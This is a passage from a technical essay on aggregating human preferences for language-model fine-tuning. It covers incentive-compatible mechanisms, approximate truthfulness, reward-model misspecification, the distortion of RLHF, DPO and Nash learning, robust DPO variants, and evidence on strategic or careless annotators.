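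Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of paying for the results: a bonus for passing a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with the agreement rate. They measure how much the company loses compared with an ideal in which it could observe quality directly. With n checked items, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and as 1/n for steady pay, and no other contract can shrink it at a faster rate than 1/n. Four times as many checks therefore cut the loss by a little more than half with the bonus and by three quarters with steady pay. A bonus gives annotators a strong reason to improve only when they are near the threshold. To set either contract well, the company has to know c, how burdensome annotators find careful work, and how much they dislike risk.

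### Adjusting influence once the answer is known

Sometimes the right answer arrives later. A navigation app can ask drivers whether a road is congested and check their answers against road sensors afterwards. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* uses such answers to change how much influence each worker has. Workers report a probability, and after every round the platform multiplies each worker's weight by

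1 − α × (average squared error),

where α sets the speed of adjustment.

A worker who thinks congestion is 70% likely expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Honest reporting therefore gives the highest expected weight, but other formulas can reward exaggeration. Hedge, a common alternative, multiplies the weight by e^(−c × error), where c is a constant. With c = 1, the same worker would raise their expected weight from 0.824 to 0.831 by reporting 80%.

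Over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln(N)/2). With 50 workers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.04 per round. The platform doesn't need to know in advance who is accurate, but it needs to learn the right answer to every question it scores, which is impossible for questions of taste.

The paper also allows for mistakes in the later answers. If they are wrong 10% of the time at random, a worker who is 90% sure does best to report 82%, and the bound on the average error per round rises by 0.2. This analysis covers only errors that are independent of each other and of what workers report. If a broken sensor never detects congestion on one road, workers who know this will learn to report that the road is clear, and the platform will give the most influence to those who predict the sensor best.

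The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to tell whether a radio channel was busy or idle. It did better than the alternatives they tried, including Hedge and the median. But whether a channel is busy is a matter of fact, and the mechanism assumes that workers want weight for its own sake. A worker who cares about one particular answer could build up a large weight through honest reports and then give up some of it to change that answer.

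## What a small incentive to misreport can do

Several of the guarantees so far leave people a small reason to lie. The pessimistic median limits the gain from lying to a multiple of κ_i√(d/n), the charges on groups limit it to 2wε when the rewards are slightly off, and Qiu and colleagues limit it to an ε that they can make small by adding participants. Whether we can safely treat such rules as truthful in practice depends on what people do when two reports are almost equally good for them, and on how much a lie harms everyone else.

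A misreport can harm others far more than it benefits the person who makes it. In the earlier example with eleven annotators, one exaggerated to gain 0.01, and the other ten lost about 1 in total. A guarantee with ε = 0.01 does not rule out this misreport.

### People who do not bother

A mechanism's designer might ignore a small gain from misreporting because people may ignore it too. Finding the best lie takes effort, and an annotator may not bother for a fraction of a cent. In *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021) study how much a seller could earn from buyers who ignore small gains. Their seller has one item and one buyer, knows only the distribution of the buyer's value, and can count on the buyer to accept any choice whose payoff is within ε of the best.

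Suppose the buyer's value for the item is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the buyer always makes the best choice, the seller should charge 0.50, which earns 0.25 on average. If ε is 0.01, the seller can list the same item twice, at 0.50 and at 0.51. A buyer who values it at 0.51 or more loses 0.01 by choosing the more expensive listing. If all such buyers choose it, average revenue rises to about 0.255, so the seller gains about half of ε.

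Balseiro and colleagues prove that a seller's gain is proportional to ε without lotteries, but that lotteries can raise the best gain to order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, when revenue curves smoothly around the best price. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 before constants, or ten times ε. More generally, if revenue falls in proportion to the distance from the best price raised to the power α, the exponent is α/(2α − 1). The gain is close to order ε when the peak is sharp (α near 1) and approaches order √ε, the largest possible order for any distribution, when the peak is nearly flat.

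The seller's gain can exceed ε because the incentive constraints form a chain. A buyer must not gain more than ε by imitating someone with a lower value, and the same limit applies to that person in turn, so the seller can take a little more at each step.

All of this assumes that a buyer with several nearly best choices picks the one that suits the seller. Economists often make this assumption, but a small ε doesn't justify it. Buyers who don't care about a difference of 0.01 could just as well take the cheaper listing. Expecting annotators to be honest whenever a lie would gain them less than ε is the same kind of assumption. Lying can also take almost no effort, because after one annotator has worked out a profitable lie and posted it online, the others only have to copy it.

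### Safety in numbers

The gain may also be small because each person is one of many. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned this into a formal criterion. It assumes that the others' reports are independent draws from a probability distribution that gives every report some chance. A mechanism is strategyproof in the large if, for any such distribution and any ε above zero, nobody can gain more than ε on average by misreporting once the population is big enough.

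The criterion separates good auctions from bad ones. An auction in which winners pay what they bid fails, because a winner pays less by bidding below their value, however many others take part. An auction in which thousands of bidders all pay the same market price passes, because one bid hardly moves the price, and a bidder who takes the price as given does best by bidding honestly.

This test is much less useful for a single shared model. Nobody has a price or an allocation of their own, and one annotator among thousands hardly affects the model, so even the Borda rule passes. Suppose 10,000 people take part as individuals in the three-group example, each belonging to the groups with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A member of group 3 would like to rank *a* first to stop *b* from winning. This changes the winner only if *a* and *b* are nearly tied, which requires almost exactly a third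 of the participants to be in group 2. The chance that misreporting changes the winner is less than 1 in 100,000, and the expected gain is less than 0.000005 on a scale where the person's favourite is worth 1.

But the other members of group 3 are in the same position. If just over 500 of its roughly 2,500 members make the swap, *a* wins, and about 3,500 people in group 2 get their last choice instead of their first. The criterion does not rule this out, because it covers only one person's change of report at a time.

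The gain also depends on what people believe. If the same member of group 3 thinks that group 2 is exactly a third of the population, the chance of casting the deciding vote rises to about 0.4%, more than 400 times as high. The criterion allows for this by letting the required population vary with the distribution, so no single population size makes the gain small for everyone. The criterion does not cover people who expect others to report in blocs, since members of a bloc don't report independently.

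### Limiting each person's influence

Differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals' data, limits how much anyone can gain by misreporting, and this limit does not depend on beliefs. A randomised rule is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, explain that if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and ε is at most 1, nobody can gain more than 2ε by lying, whatever the others report.

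If k people change their reports together, the factor is e^(kε). The guarantee therefore covers groups, which ordinary strategyproofness does not, but it weakens as the group grows. With ε = 0.001, one person can raise the probability of an outcome by up to about 0.1%, and 500 people acting together can raise it by up to about 65%.

A common way to achieve this is the exponential mechanism, which chooses each outcome with probability proportional to

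e^(ε × quality / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that one report can change the quality of any outcome. A model trained with a KL penalty has the same form. Pai and Roth do not discuss language models, but the calculation carries over. If one annotator can change the reward of any output by at most Δ, then each response that the model samples is 2Δ/β-differentially private. Suppose the reward is the average of 10,000 people's scores, each between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Then 2Δ/β is 0.002. Lowering β to 0.01 would make the model better at maximising the reward, but would also give each person ten times as much influence.

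Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, point out that if no report makes much difference, every report is nearly optimal, so honesty has no special advantage. A lie can even be better than the truth in every situation, with bad results for the designer.

Suppose 10,000 buyers would each pay up to 1.2 for a piece of software, and the seller chooses a price of ½ or 1 by the exponential mechanism, with revenue as the quality score and ε = 0.01. If everyone reports honestly, the price is almost certainly 1 and revenue is 10,000. But a buyer who claims a value of ½ makes the lower price slightly more likely, whatever the others report, and can still buy at either price. Lying is therefore a dominant strategy, even though it never gains one buyer more than about 0.0006. If everyone lies, the price is almost certainly ½ and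 the seller loses half the revenue.

Nissim and colleagues solve this by occasionally using a second mechanism in which lying leaves a person worse off. In the example, the seller could draw the price at random 1% of the time and sell only to buyers whose reported value is at least that price. A buyer who claimed ½ would miss a purchase worth 0.2 whenever the random price was 1. The lie costs the buyer 0.001 on average, which is more than it can gain them, so honesty is strictly best whatever the others do. Average revenue falls by only about 0.25%. With n people, the general version falls short of the designer's best outcome by an amount of order √(ln(n)/n).

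### A slightly wrong model

For the pessimistic median and the charges on groups, ε comes from estimation error, which recruiting more people does not remove. To reduce it, the developer needs more comparisons from each annotator or a more accurate calculation of rewards, and neither is enough if the reward model is misspecified. A small error of this kind can do great damage even without thousands of people lying.

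Suppose a seller with no costs charges 1 for a small item and 4 for a large one. A third of buyers value the small item at 2 and the large one at 5, and the rest value either item at 1. Buyers in the first group gain 1 from either item, and the usual assumption is that they break the tie in the seller's favor by choosing the large one. The seller then earns an average of 2 per buyer, and no other menu would earn more given these values.

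Now suppose the large item is really worth 4.99 to them. They would gain 0.99 from it and 1 from the small item, so they buy the small one. Revenue from each of them falls from 4 to 1, and average revenue halves. In effect, they gain 0.01 by misreporting which kind of buyer they are.

Cutting both prices by a tenth gets these buyers to choose the large item again. It now costs 3.6 and the small one 0.9, so they gain 1.39 from the large item and 1.10 from the small one. Average revenue recovers to 1.8. Taking 0.2 off both prices would not help, because it makes both items more attractive by the same amount.

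Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, turn this into a general method. The seller finds the best menu for the model, then discounts each item by a fixed share of its profit, so the most profitable items get the largest discounts. The seller's loss shrinks to zero as the model approaches the truth. They also prove that schemes that start from the same menu but don't share profit this way cannot guarantee that the loss shrinks to zero.

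The result depends on non-local constraints, which make buyers indifferent between very different items. If buyers are indifferent only between their own item and the next size down, a small error moves them to an item that earns almost as much, and the loss shrinks as the model becomes finer. In the example, buyers were indifferent between an item that earned 4 and one that earned 1.

*Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, describes a case where refining the model never helps. In a version with simple numbers, a generic item is worth 1 to everyone, and buyers' tastes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. A buyer with taste t above 1 values an item made for that taste at t, and any other tailored item at t minus 2 for each unit of mismatch. The rest prefer the generic item. A seller who could tailor items to every taste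 would charge 1 for the generic item and t for the item made for taste t, earning an average of 1.25 per buyer. Every buyer of a tailored item would then be indifferent between it and the generic one.

Suppose the seller's model includes only tastes at intervals of 0.01. A buyer with taste 1.505 values the item for taste 1.50 at 1.495. That is less than its price of 1.50, so the buyer chooses the generic item. Everyone whose taste falls between the modelled ones does the same, and average revenue is 1. Intervals of 0.0001 would give the same result. If the seller instead takes 10% off every price, the buyer with taste 1.505 gains 0.145 from the tailored item and 0.10 from the generic one, and average revenue is about 1.12.

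The size of the discount comes from a trade-off. Let δ be the largest error in a buyer's value for any item, as a fraction of the largest possible profit, and let τ be the share of profit that the seller gives back. Errors in the values of two items can shift a buyer's comparison between them by at most 2δ. So if a buyer still chooses a less profitable item than the model predicted, the difference between the two discounts is at most 2δ, and the difference in profit is at most 2δ/τ. The discount itself costs at most τ. The sum τ + 2δ/τ is smallest when τ = √(2δ), where it equals 2√(2δ). Madarász and Prat apply this argument twice, once to compare the best true menu with the best menu for the model and once to go from the model back to real buyers. The total loss is therefore at most

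4√(2δ).

In the two-item example, δ is 0.01/5, so the seller should give back 6.3%. The bound on the loss is about 1.3 per buyer, but the actual loss would be 0.12. Because the bound grows with the square root of the model's error, the model has to be four times as accurate to halve it. Balseiro and colleagues derive their ceiling of order √ε from a similar argument, which they credit to Noam Nisan, for turning an approximately incentive compatible mechanism into an exactly incentive compatible one. The seller also needs to know how large the errors could be, and the model must have the right proportion of buyers close to each modelled buyer.

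### Slack without prices

The lesson for designers is to avoid leaving people almost indifferent between the choice the designer needs and one that does serious damage. The seller gives up some profit to make buyers clearly prefer the needed choice. Madarász and Prat study only sellers who can change prices, so applying the idea to model training is an inference. A developer who can't set prices would have to give up some performance on the training objective instead.

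The compromise rule from the section on voting is one way to do this. Suppose random dictatorship would give A and B 0.5 each, and the developer can propose one of two compromises. One is worth an estimated 0.51 to A and 0.75 to B, and the other is worth an estimated 0.60 to each. The first has the higher total, 1.26 against 1.20. But if it is really worth 0.49 to A, A refuses it, and the total falls to 1.00. A developer whose estimates could be off by 0.05 has good reason to propose the second, giving up 0.06 to avoid a possible loss of about 0.24.

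A larger KL penalty also limits the damage from small errors. Suppose the starting model produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 0.01. With β = 0.001, the trained model almost always produces the better one, and an error that reverses the difference makes it almost always produce the worse one. With β = 0.1, the same error only reduces the better output's share from 52.5% to 47.5%. However, a larger penalty doesn't give anyone a reason to be honest, and many small lies can still add up, as they did for the software seller.

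To give annotators a reason to report truthfully, a developer could adapt the second mechanism that Nissim and colleagues propose. In one of their examples, a government chooses two of three retraining programmes to fund. It occasionally picks the two at random and assigns each person to whichever of them that person said they preferred. A developer could occasionally pick two candidate answers at random and show an annotator the one that ranks higher in their own reports.

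Suppose the developer does this for 2% of the queries in the three-group example. The random pair is *a* and *c* a third of the time, and a member of group 3 who falsely ranks *a* above *c* then gets *a* instead of *c* and loses 0.5. Averaged over all queries, the loss is about 0.003. With 10,000 participants, this is more than the expected gain from the lie, which is about 0.002 even for someone who believes that *a* and *b* are exactly tied. The method works only for annotators who use the model themselves, and it does not stop them from exaggerating how strongly they feel, since that leaves their ranking unchanged.

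## Errors in the reward model

Even if every annotator answers honestly, the trained model can serve people badly, because the Bradley–Terry model can accurately describe each person's preferences without accurately describing those of the population as a whole.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Half give outputs a, b and c rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half give all three the same reward. The first half prefer a to b 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so a beats b in 69% of comparisons. By the same calculation, b beats c in 69% and a beats c in 74%.

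No single set of rewards gives these three figures. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain, so two steps of 69% would mean that a beats c 83% of the time. The best fit puts neighbouring rewards 0.63 apart, which predicts 65% for each neighbouring pair and 78% for a against c. All three predictions would stay wrong even with unlimited data. The curve σ flattens when reward differences are large, so averaging people's probabilities does not give the probability for someone with the average reward.

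A reward model can also be too simple. Suppose its only feature is length, and people usually prefer longer answers. It will then score a 50-word answer containing a mistake above a correct 40-word one, even if every annotator prefers the correct one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem showing that rewards built as weighted sums of features can contradict a unanimous preference under any of the usual fitting methods. An unrestricted fit would follow the Borda count, which never contradicts a unanimous preference.

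### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion. This is the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). The number s measures how sharply people choose. If someone picks their least favourite output over their favourite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6. Some randomness is useful because a person who only slightly prefers x will choose it only slightly more than half the time, so choice frequencies carry some information about how strongly people feel. The frequencies carried no such information in the Pell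 Grant example, where people always chose what they preferred.

The information is still incomplete. Suppose 19% of users value output a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With s = 4.6, every pair of outputs then splits almost exactly evenly. Average utility is 0.19 for a and 0.08 for any other output, but a developer who asks each person for one comparison has no way to tell which output is a. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that, when there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

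D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is 2.34 for s = 4.6 and close to s/2 when s is large.

| Method | Distortion if the model can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | At most D², and at least about s when s is large | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

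Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and uses β times the log of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one as the reward. In this setting, it gives the same result as RLHF. With s = 4.6, D² is 5.5.

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use rewards. It looks for a model whose outputs people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other allowed model. In the three-group example, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the resulting model gives outputs a, b and c 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. Each output wins exactly half its comparisons with this mixture.

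The proof of its bound is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(s(u − v)) − ½ ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s.

Let u be a person's utility from an output of the trained model, and v their utility from an output of the model with the highest average utility. The trained model wins at least half of its contests with that model, so the left side of the inequality is at least zero on average. The right side must then also be at least zero on average, so the highest average utility is at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the trained model's average utility. The proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, once for each output's contests with the rest, which gives D².

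Asking each person more than once could do better. If each user in the example compared a with two other outputs, about 31% would choose a both times. For any other output, compared with two outputs that are not a, the figure would be 25%. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each is. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel. But RLHF and Nash learning ignore which answers came from the same person, and their lower bound remains D however many comparisons each person makes.

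A developer that knows something about its users can also give different people different models. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, achieve the bound D for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everybody in a group has the same favourite output, and the model can produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Both figures are much lower than the worst case. The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to each.

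### How the choice of pairs matters

RLHF's exponential distortion comes from a mismatch between the outputs people compare and the outputs the model can produce. Suppose 96% of users value outputs a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 4% value only b, at 1. Output c is the best by far, but the starting model almost never produces it, and the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting one. In practice, that leaves a, with an average utility of 0.19, and b, with 0.04.

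With s = 4.6, people prefer a to b 69% of the time. But b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c only 4.4% of the time, because b has a few enthusiastic supporters. If c appears in the pairs 100 times as often as a or b, comparisons with c dominate the fit and b gets the higher reward. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, and users get about a fifth of the possible utility. Nash learning chooses a because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

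This example draws the two outputs in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues show that if the developer can favour particular combinations, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any value of s. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same kind of model to users' votes, shows new and highly ranked models more often. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when the pairs come from the starting model, which is a common way to collect them.

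Which pairs of outputs people compare can matter even when everyone has the same rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three outputs and a model too simple to represent every set of probabilities over them. Even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO lowers the average reward below that of the starting model, while two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it. DPO avoids this failure if people compare the first two outputs with each other much more often than they compare the other pairs.

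### Correcting one estimate with another

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) adapts a method that statisticians use to estimate the effects of medical treatments. The method combines two estimates, only one of which has to be right. The first is a preference model ĝ, which predicts how often people prefer one output to another and need not follow Bradley–Terry. The second is an estimate of the reference policy, the model that generated the responses in the dataset.

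The aim is to estimate how often people would prefer a candidate model's outputs to the reference policy's. For each comparison between responses y₁ and y₂, let z be 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all comparisons of

½[ĝ(π, y₁) + ĝ(π, y₂)] + ½[w(y₁) − w(y₂)] × [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)].

Here ĝ(π, y) is the predicted chance that an output of the candidate π beats y, and w(y) is the candidate's probability of producing y divided by the reference policy's estimated probability. The first part is the preference model's prediction, and the second corrects it using its errors on real comparisons, with more weight on responses the candidate would produce often.

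Suppose the reference policy writes x and y equally often, the candidate always writes x, and people prefer x to y 80% of the time. If x against x counts as half a win, the candidate's true win rate is 65%. If the preference model wrongly predicts 60% instead of 80%, the first part of the estimate is 55%. With the correct weights, 2 for x and 0 for y, the correction adds 10 points on average, which brings the average estimate to the true 65%.

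Suppose the developer also thinks that the reference policy writes x only 40% of the time. The weight on x becomes 2.5 instead of 2, the correction becomes 12.5 points and the estimate is 67.5%. The remaining error of 2.5 points is the 25% error in the weight times the 10-point error in the prediction. If the preference model had been right, z − ĝ would have averaged zero, so the wrong weight would have caused no error on average.

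Xu and colleagues then train the model to maximise this estimate minus a KL penalty. When Bradley–Terry holds, their bound on the lost reward contains only the product of the errors in the reward model and the reference policy. Their bound for ordinary RLHF contains the whole error in the reward model, and their bound for DPO contains the whole error in the reference policy. A developer who generated the responses with its own model can look up the reference policy's probabilities, but many public datasets mix responses from several models.

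The method also requires the reference policy to have a reasonable chance of producing anything the candidate might produce. In the example, if the preference model was right, the correction only adds noise, with a standard error of 2.8 points after 100 comparisons. If the reference policy wrote x only 1% of the time, the developer would need about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the noise that low. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap very large weights, which reduces the noise but makes the correction inexact.

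One test of the estimator used film reviews with a known true win rate of 68.1%. When both the preference model and the reference policy were wrong, the error was large and hardly fell after 800 comparisons. When either was right, the error was much smaller. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1, so the test did not cover a model with a consistent bias. For summaries of Reddit posts, where the reference policy was wrong, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to those of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. On a dialogue dataset, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat ordinary RLHF 57% of the time but did only about as well as DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best.

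Even a perfect estimate of the win rate would not help the Pell Grant chatbot, because responses that mention the grant lose most comparisons. When the reference policy produces all outputs equally often, the win-rate objective ranks them by Borda count, as an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit does.

### Assuming the worst about rewards

A more cautious approach is to train the model assuming the worst rewards that are plausible given the data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes a pessimistic version of DPO in which the true reward of each output can differ from the estimate r̂ by up to κ. The worst case is always r̂ − κ, so each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^((r̂ − κ)/β). A developer can therefore apply the method to a finished DPO model by multiplying each output's probability by e^(−κ/β)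 and rescaling.

Suppose two outputs start with equal probabilities, their estimated rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, and β is 0.1. After ordinary training, the model produces the second output 73% of the time. If people have compared the second output less often, so that its κ is 0.2 and the first output's is 0.05, a model trained pessimistically produces it only 38% of the time. If the estimates were right, pessimistic training lowers the average reward from 0.573 to 0.538. If κ is the same for every output, it cancels out.

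Ahmed and colleagues calculate κ from the number of times people have compared each pair. An output's κ is small if many comparisons link it to the others, directly or through a chain. Suppose people have compared a with b 900 times and b with c 9 times, but have never compared a with c. Then κ is about twice as large for c as for a or b. The formula contains a constant that the paper does not specify. If that constant is 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the developer wants 95% confidence, then κ is about 2.5 larger for c than for a. Two rewards can differ by at most 2, so c's extra penalty would outweigh any evidence that c is better.

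The more serious limitation is that this calculation assumes the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so the method protects against having too few comparisons but not against misspecification. As the comparisons accumulate, κ shrinks to zero whether or not the model is right. In the earlier example with rewards of 4, 2 and 0, unlimited data would leave the developer with an uncertainty set containing only the wrong rewards.

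The evidence for it is also limited. In a simulated grid with risky and safe actions, it achieved a 6.9% higher return than DPO, with 73% fewer safety-constraint violations. For a language model with half a billion parameters, Ahmed and colleagues replaced κ with a simpler ambiguity score. The model's agreement with people's preferences stayed at 58% (confidence interval 48% to 67% or 68%), so it may have been no better than chance.

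### Allowing for error in the preference probabilities

DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treats the prompts and responses as reliable but allows for errors in people's judgments. Kim and colleagues argue that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, but that collecting more data does not remove the errors and inconsistency in the judgments.

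For each pair, the developer needs an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first output. Training uses the worst probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q).

The worst p is the one that most contradicts what the model currently favours. It is q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the model favours the first output and q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if it favours the second, with p kept between 0 and 1. With this formula, the method takes only slightly more compute than DPO.

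With ρ = 0.1 and q = 70%, the worst p is 55.5%, and the reward difference that best fits the pair falls from 0.85 to 0.22. With the same ρ, any pair with a split between 35% and 65% counts as a tie when considered on its own. The method therefore stops the model from becoming confident when the judgments are mixed. But if q is 0 or 1, p can only equal q, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. It therefore has no effect on a dataset with one yes-or-no label per pair unless the developer softens the labels, for example by replacing 1 with 0.95, or gets q from several annotators, an AI judge or a reward model.

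Kim and colleagues chose ρ by hand and tested values from 0.008 to 0.1. To create noise, they mixed each preference probability with its opposite. If the true probability is 90% and the share of noise is 30%, the probability used in training is 66%, and ρ would have to be at least 0.26 for the set to include the truth, which is larger than any value they tested. With 60% noise, the probability used in training is 42%, which reverses the preference.

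The table shows the percentage of generated responses that beat the preferred response in the dataset, with ρ = 0.1. In the last two rows, a language model writes scoring rules for allocating calls in a maternal health programme, and an AI judge compares the results.

| Task and judge | Noise | DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, reward model | None | 29.8 | 27.2 |
| | 30% | 28.2 | 27.0 |
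| | 60% | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| General instructions, AI judge | None | 43.8 | 40.3 |
| | 30% | 36.2 | 33.5 |
| | 60% | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| Health programme, AI judge | None | 55.0 | 35.3 |
| | 30% | 45.0 | 63.9 |

On general instructions, DPO-PRO did worse than DPO unless the noise was strong enough to reverse most preferences. With ρ = 0.008 and no noise, it did better than DPO according to the reward model (32.6%) but slightly worse according to the AI judge (43.2%). In the health programme, it lost about 20 points without noise and gained about 19 with noise. A developer who does not know how noisy the judgments are therefore cannot tell whether the method will help.

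DPO-PRO also treats real disagreement as noise. In the Pell Grant example, q is accurate at 20%, and the error is using it to measure welfare. To stop the chatbot from preferring to leave the grant out, ρ would have to be at least 0.56. Every pair with a split between 20% and 80% would then count as a tie.

### What happens if people lie

The papers on Nash learning, doubly robust alignment, pessimistic DPO and DPO-PRO all assume the comparisons are honest, though possibly noisy. None of them analyses whether an annotator could gain by lying. In the three-group example, someone can gain by lying under each of these methods, assuming that the developer has plenty of data, shows all pairs equally often and starts from a model that produces the three outputs equally often.

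Doubly robust alignment and pessimistic DPO both favour b when everyone is honest, as RLHF does. The doubly robust method estimates the same win rates, and κ is the same for all three outputs, so it cancels out. If group 3 falsely ranks a first, both methods favour a, as the Borda rule did.

Under Nash learning and DPO-PRO, group 1 has a reason to lie if it likes its second choice well enough. Suppose it values a at 1, b at 0.8 and c at 0. With honest reports, Nash learning produces a, b and c 50%, 20% and 30% of the time, which is worth 0.66 to group 1. If group 1 ranks b first, b beats both other outputs and Nash learning always produces it, which is worth 0.80. Under DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1, honest reports give all three outputs equal rewards, because the majorities form a cycle and the worst-case probabilities are close enough to even. The model stays as it started, which is worth 0.60 to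 group 1. If group 1 ranks b first and β is 0.1, the model produces b 98% of the time, which is worth 0.79.

Other researchers design training methods that tolerate a certain share of corrupted labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their own work from this research because those researchers treat false labels as an attack, rather than as the choice of a labeler who wants a particular model. Such methods can limit the damage from false labels without removing the labeler's incentive to lie.

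Their pessimistic median comes closest to handling both problems. Its proof shows that an annotator's incentive to lie comes from uncertainty about that annotator's own weights. If the developer knew one annotator's weights exactly and only estimated everyone else's, honesty would still be a dominant strategy for that annotator, even though the algorithm assumes the worst about the others. Pessimism can therefore be compatible with honesty if the developer combines people's weights by a median, but it does not create honesty by itself, as the earlier example of Pessimistic Social Welfare showed.

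A misspecified reward model would weaken the median's guarantee too. An annotator's estimated weights could stay wrong no matter how many comparisons they make, so the theorem's limit on how much they could gain by lying would no longer be reliable.

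## Annotators who are mistaken, careless or undecided

An aggregation rule can make honesty an annotator's best strategy, but honest answers can still be wrong. Annotators may misjudge what a model can do, stop paying attention, or have no opinion to report. Researchers have documented these problems much better than they have documented lying.

### What people have actually done

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) provides the best evidence that people change their answers to shape an AI. Its participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Some responders knew that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these responders gave up money to teach the AI to make fair offers, even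 when they would never play against it. They continued to do this in a later session, after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. The stakes were small, at $1 to $6, and each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

These people were not calculating as group 1 does in the three-group example. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. A selfish player would accept unfair offers, which pays now and also teaches the AI to accept unfair offers in future, but participants rejected them. It is also debatable whether this is misreporting. Someone who turns down a low offer only because an AI is learning from the response misleads a developer who wants to predict how people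 play, but may be giving a sincere answer about how the AI should play.

Many people also ignore the fact that they are training anything. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most chose not to read how. Those who didn't read behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who did read rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, the two groups may have differed from the start.

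Evidence of strategy is clearer where people shape their own recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), which used a custom music player, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour to recommendation algorithms in daily life. Some ignore things they like so that they won't see too much of them later. But an annotator usually has much less effect on a shared model than a listener has on their own recommendations.

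There is even less evidence of annotators who mark the worse answer as better in order to steer a language model. The work on the Borda count, the pessimistic median and charges for influence assumes or simulates such annotators and reports no real cases. The subjects who lied in the experiment by Brown and colleagues were misreporting types the experimenters gave them. Strategic annotators may exist undetected, since they would be hard to catch, but nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

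Carelessness is easier to find. In a driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, only 146 of 259 participants passed the quality checks, which included preferring a car that drives normally to one that hits a guardrail. Participants also had to be extremely confident to pass, so some who failed may only have been cautious. Workers can also let a language model answer for them. The AEA RCT Registry's *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* describes a trial, due to end in December 2026, of how pay and bonuses affect this.

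### Overrating the model

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study annotators who compare short clips of an agent acting, such as a car driving. The usual assumption is that annotators add up the rewards in each clip. A later alternative, the regret model, assumes that they judge each action by how well things could go if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the one that the annotator imagines:

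P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(α × [advantage of clip 1 − advantage of clip 2]).

A clip's advantage is the sum of γ^t A(s_t, a_t) over its steps. A(s, a) is the total reward the annotator expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as the annotator imagines, minus the total the annotator expects if the agent behaves that way from s onward. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less, and α measures how consistently the annotator chooses the clip with the higher advantage.

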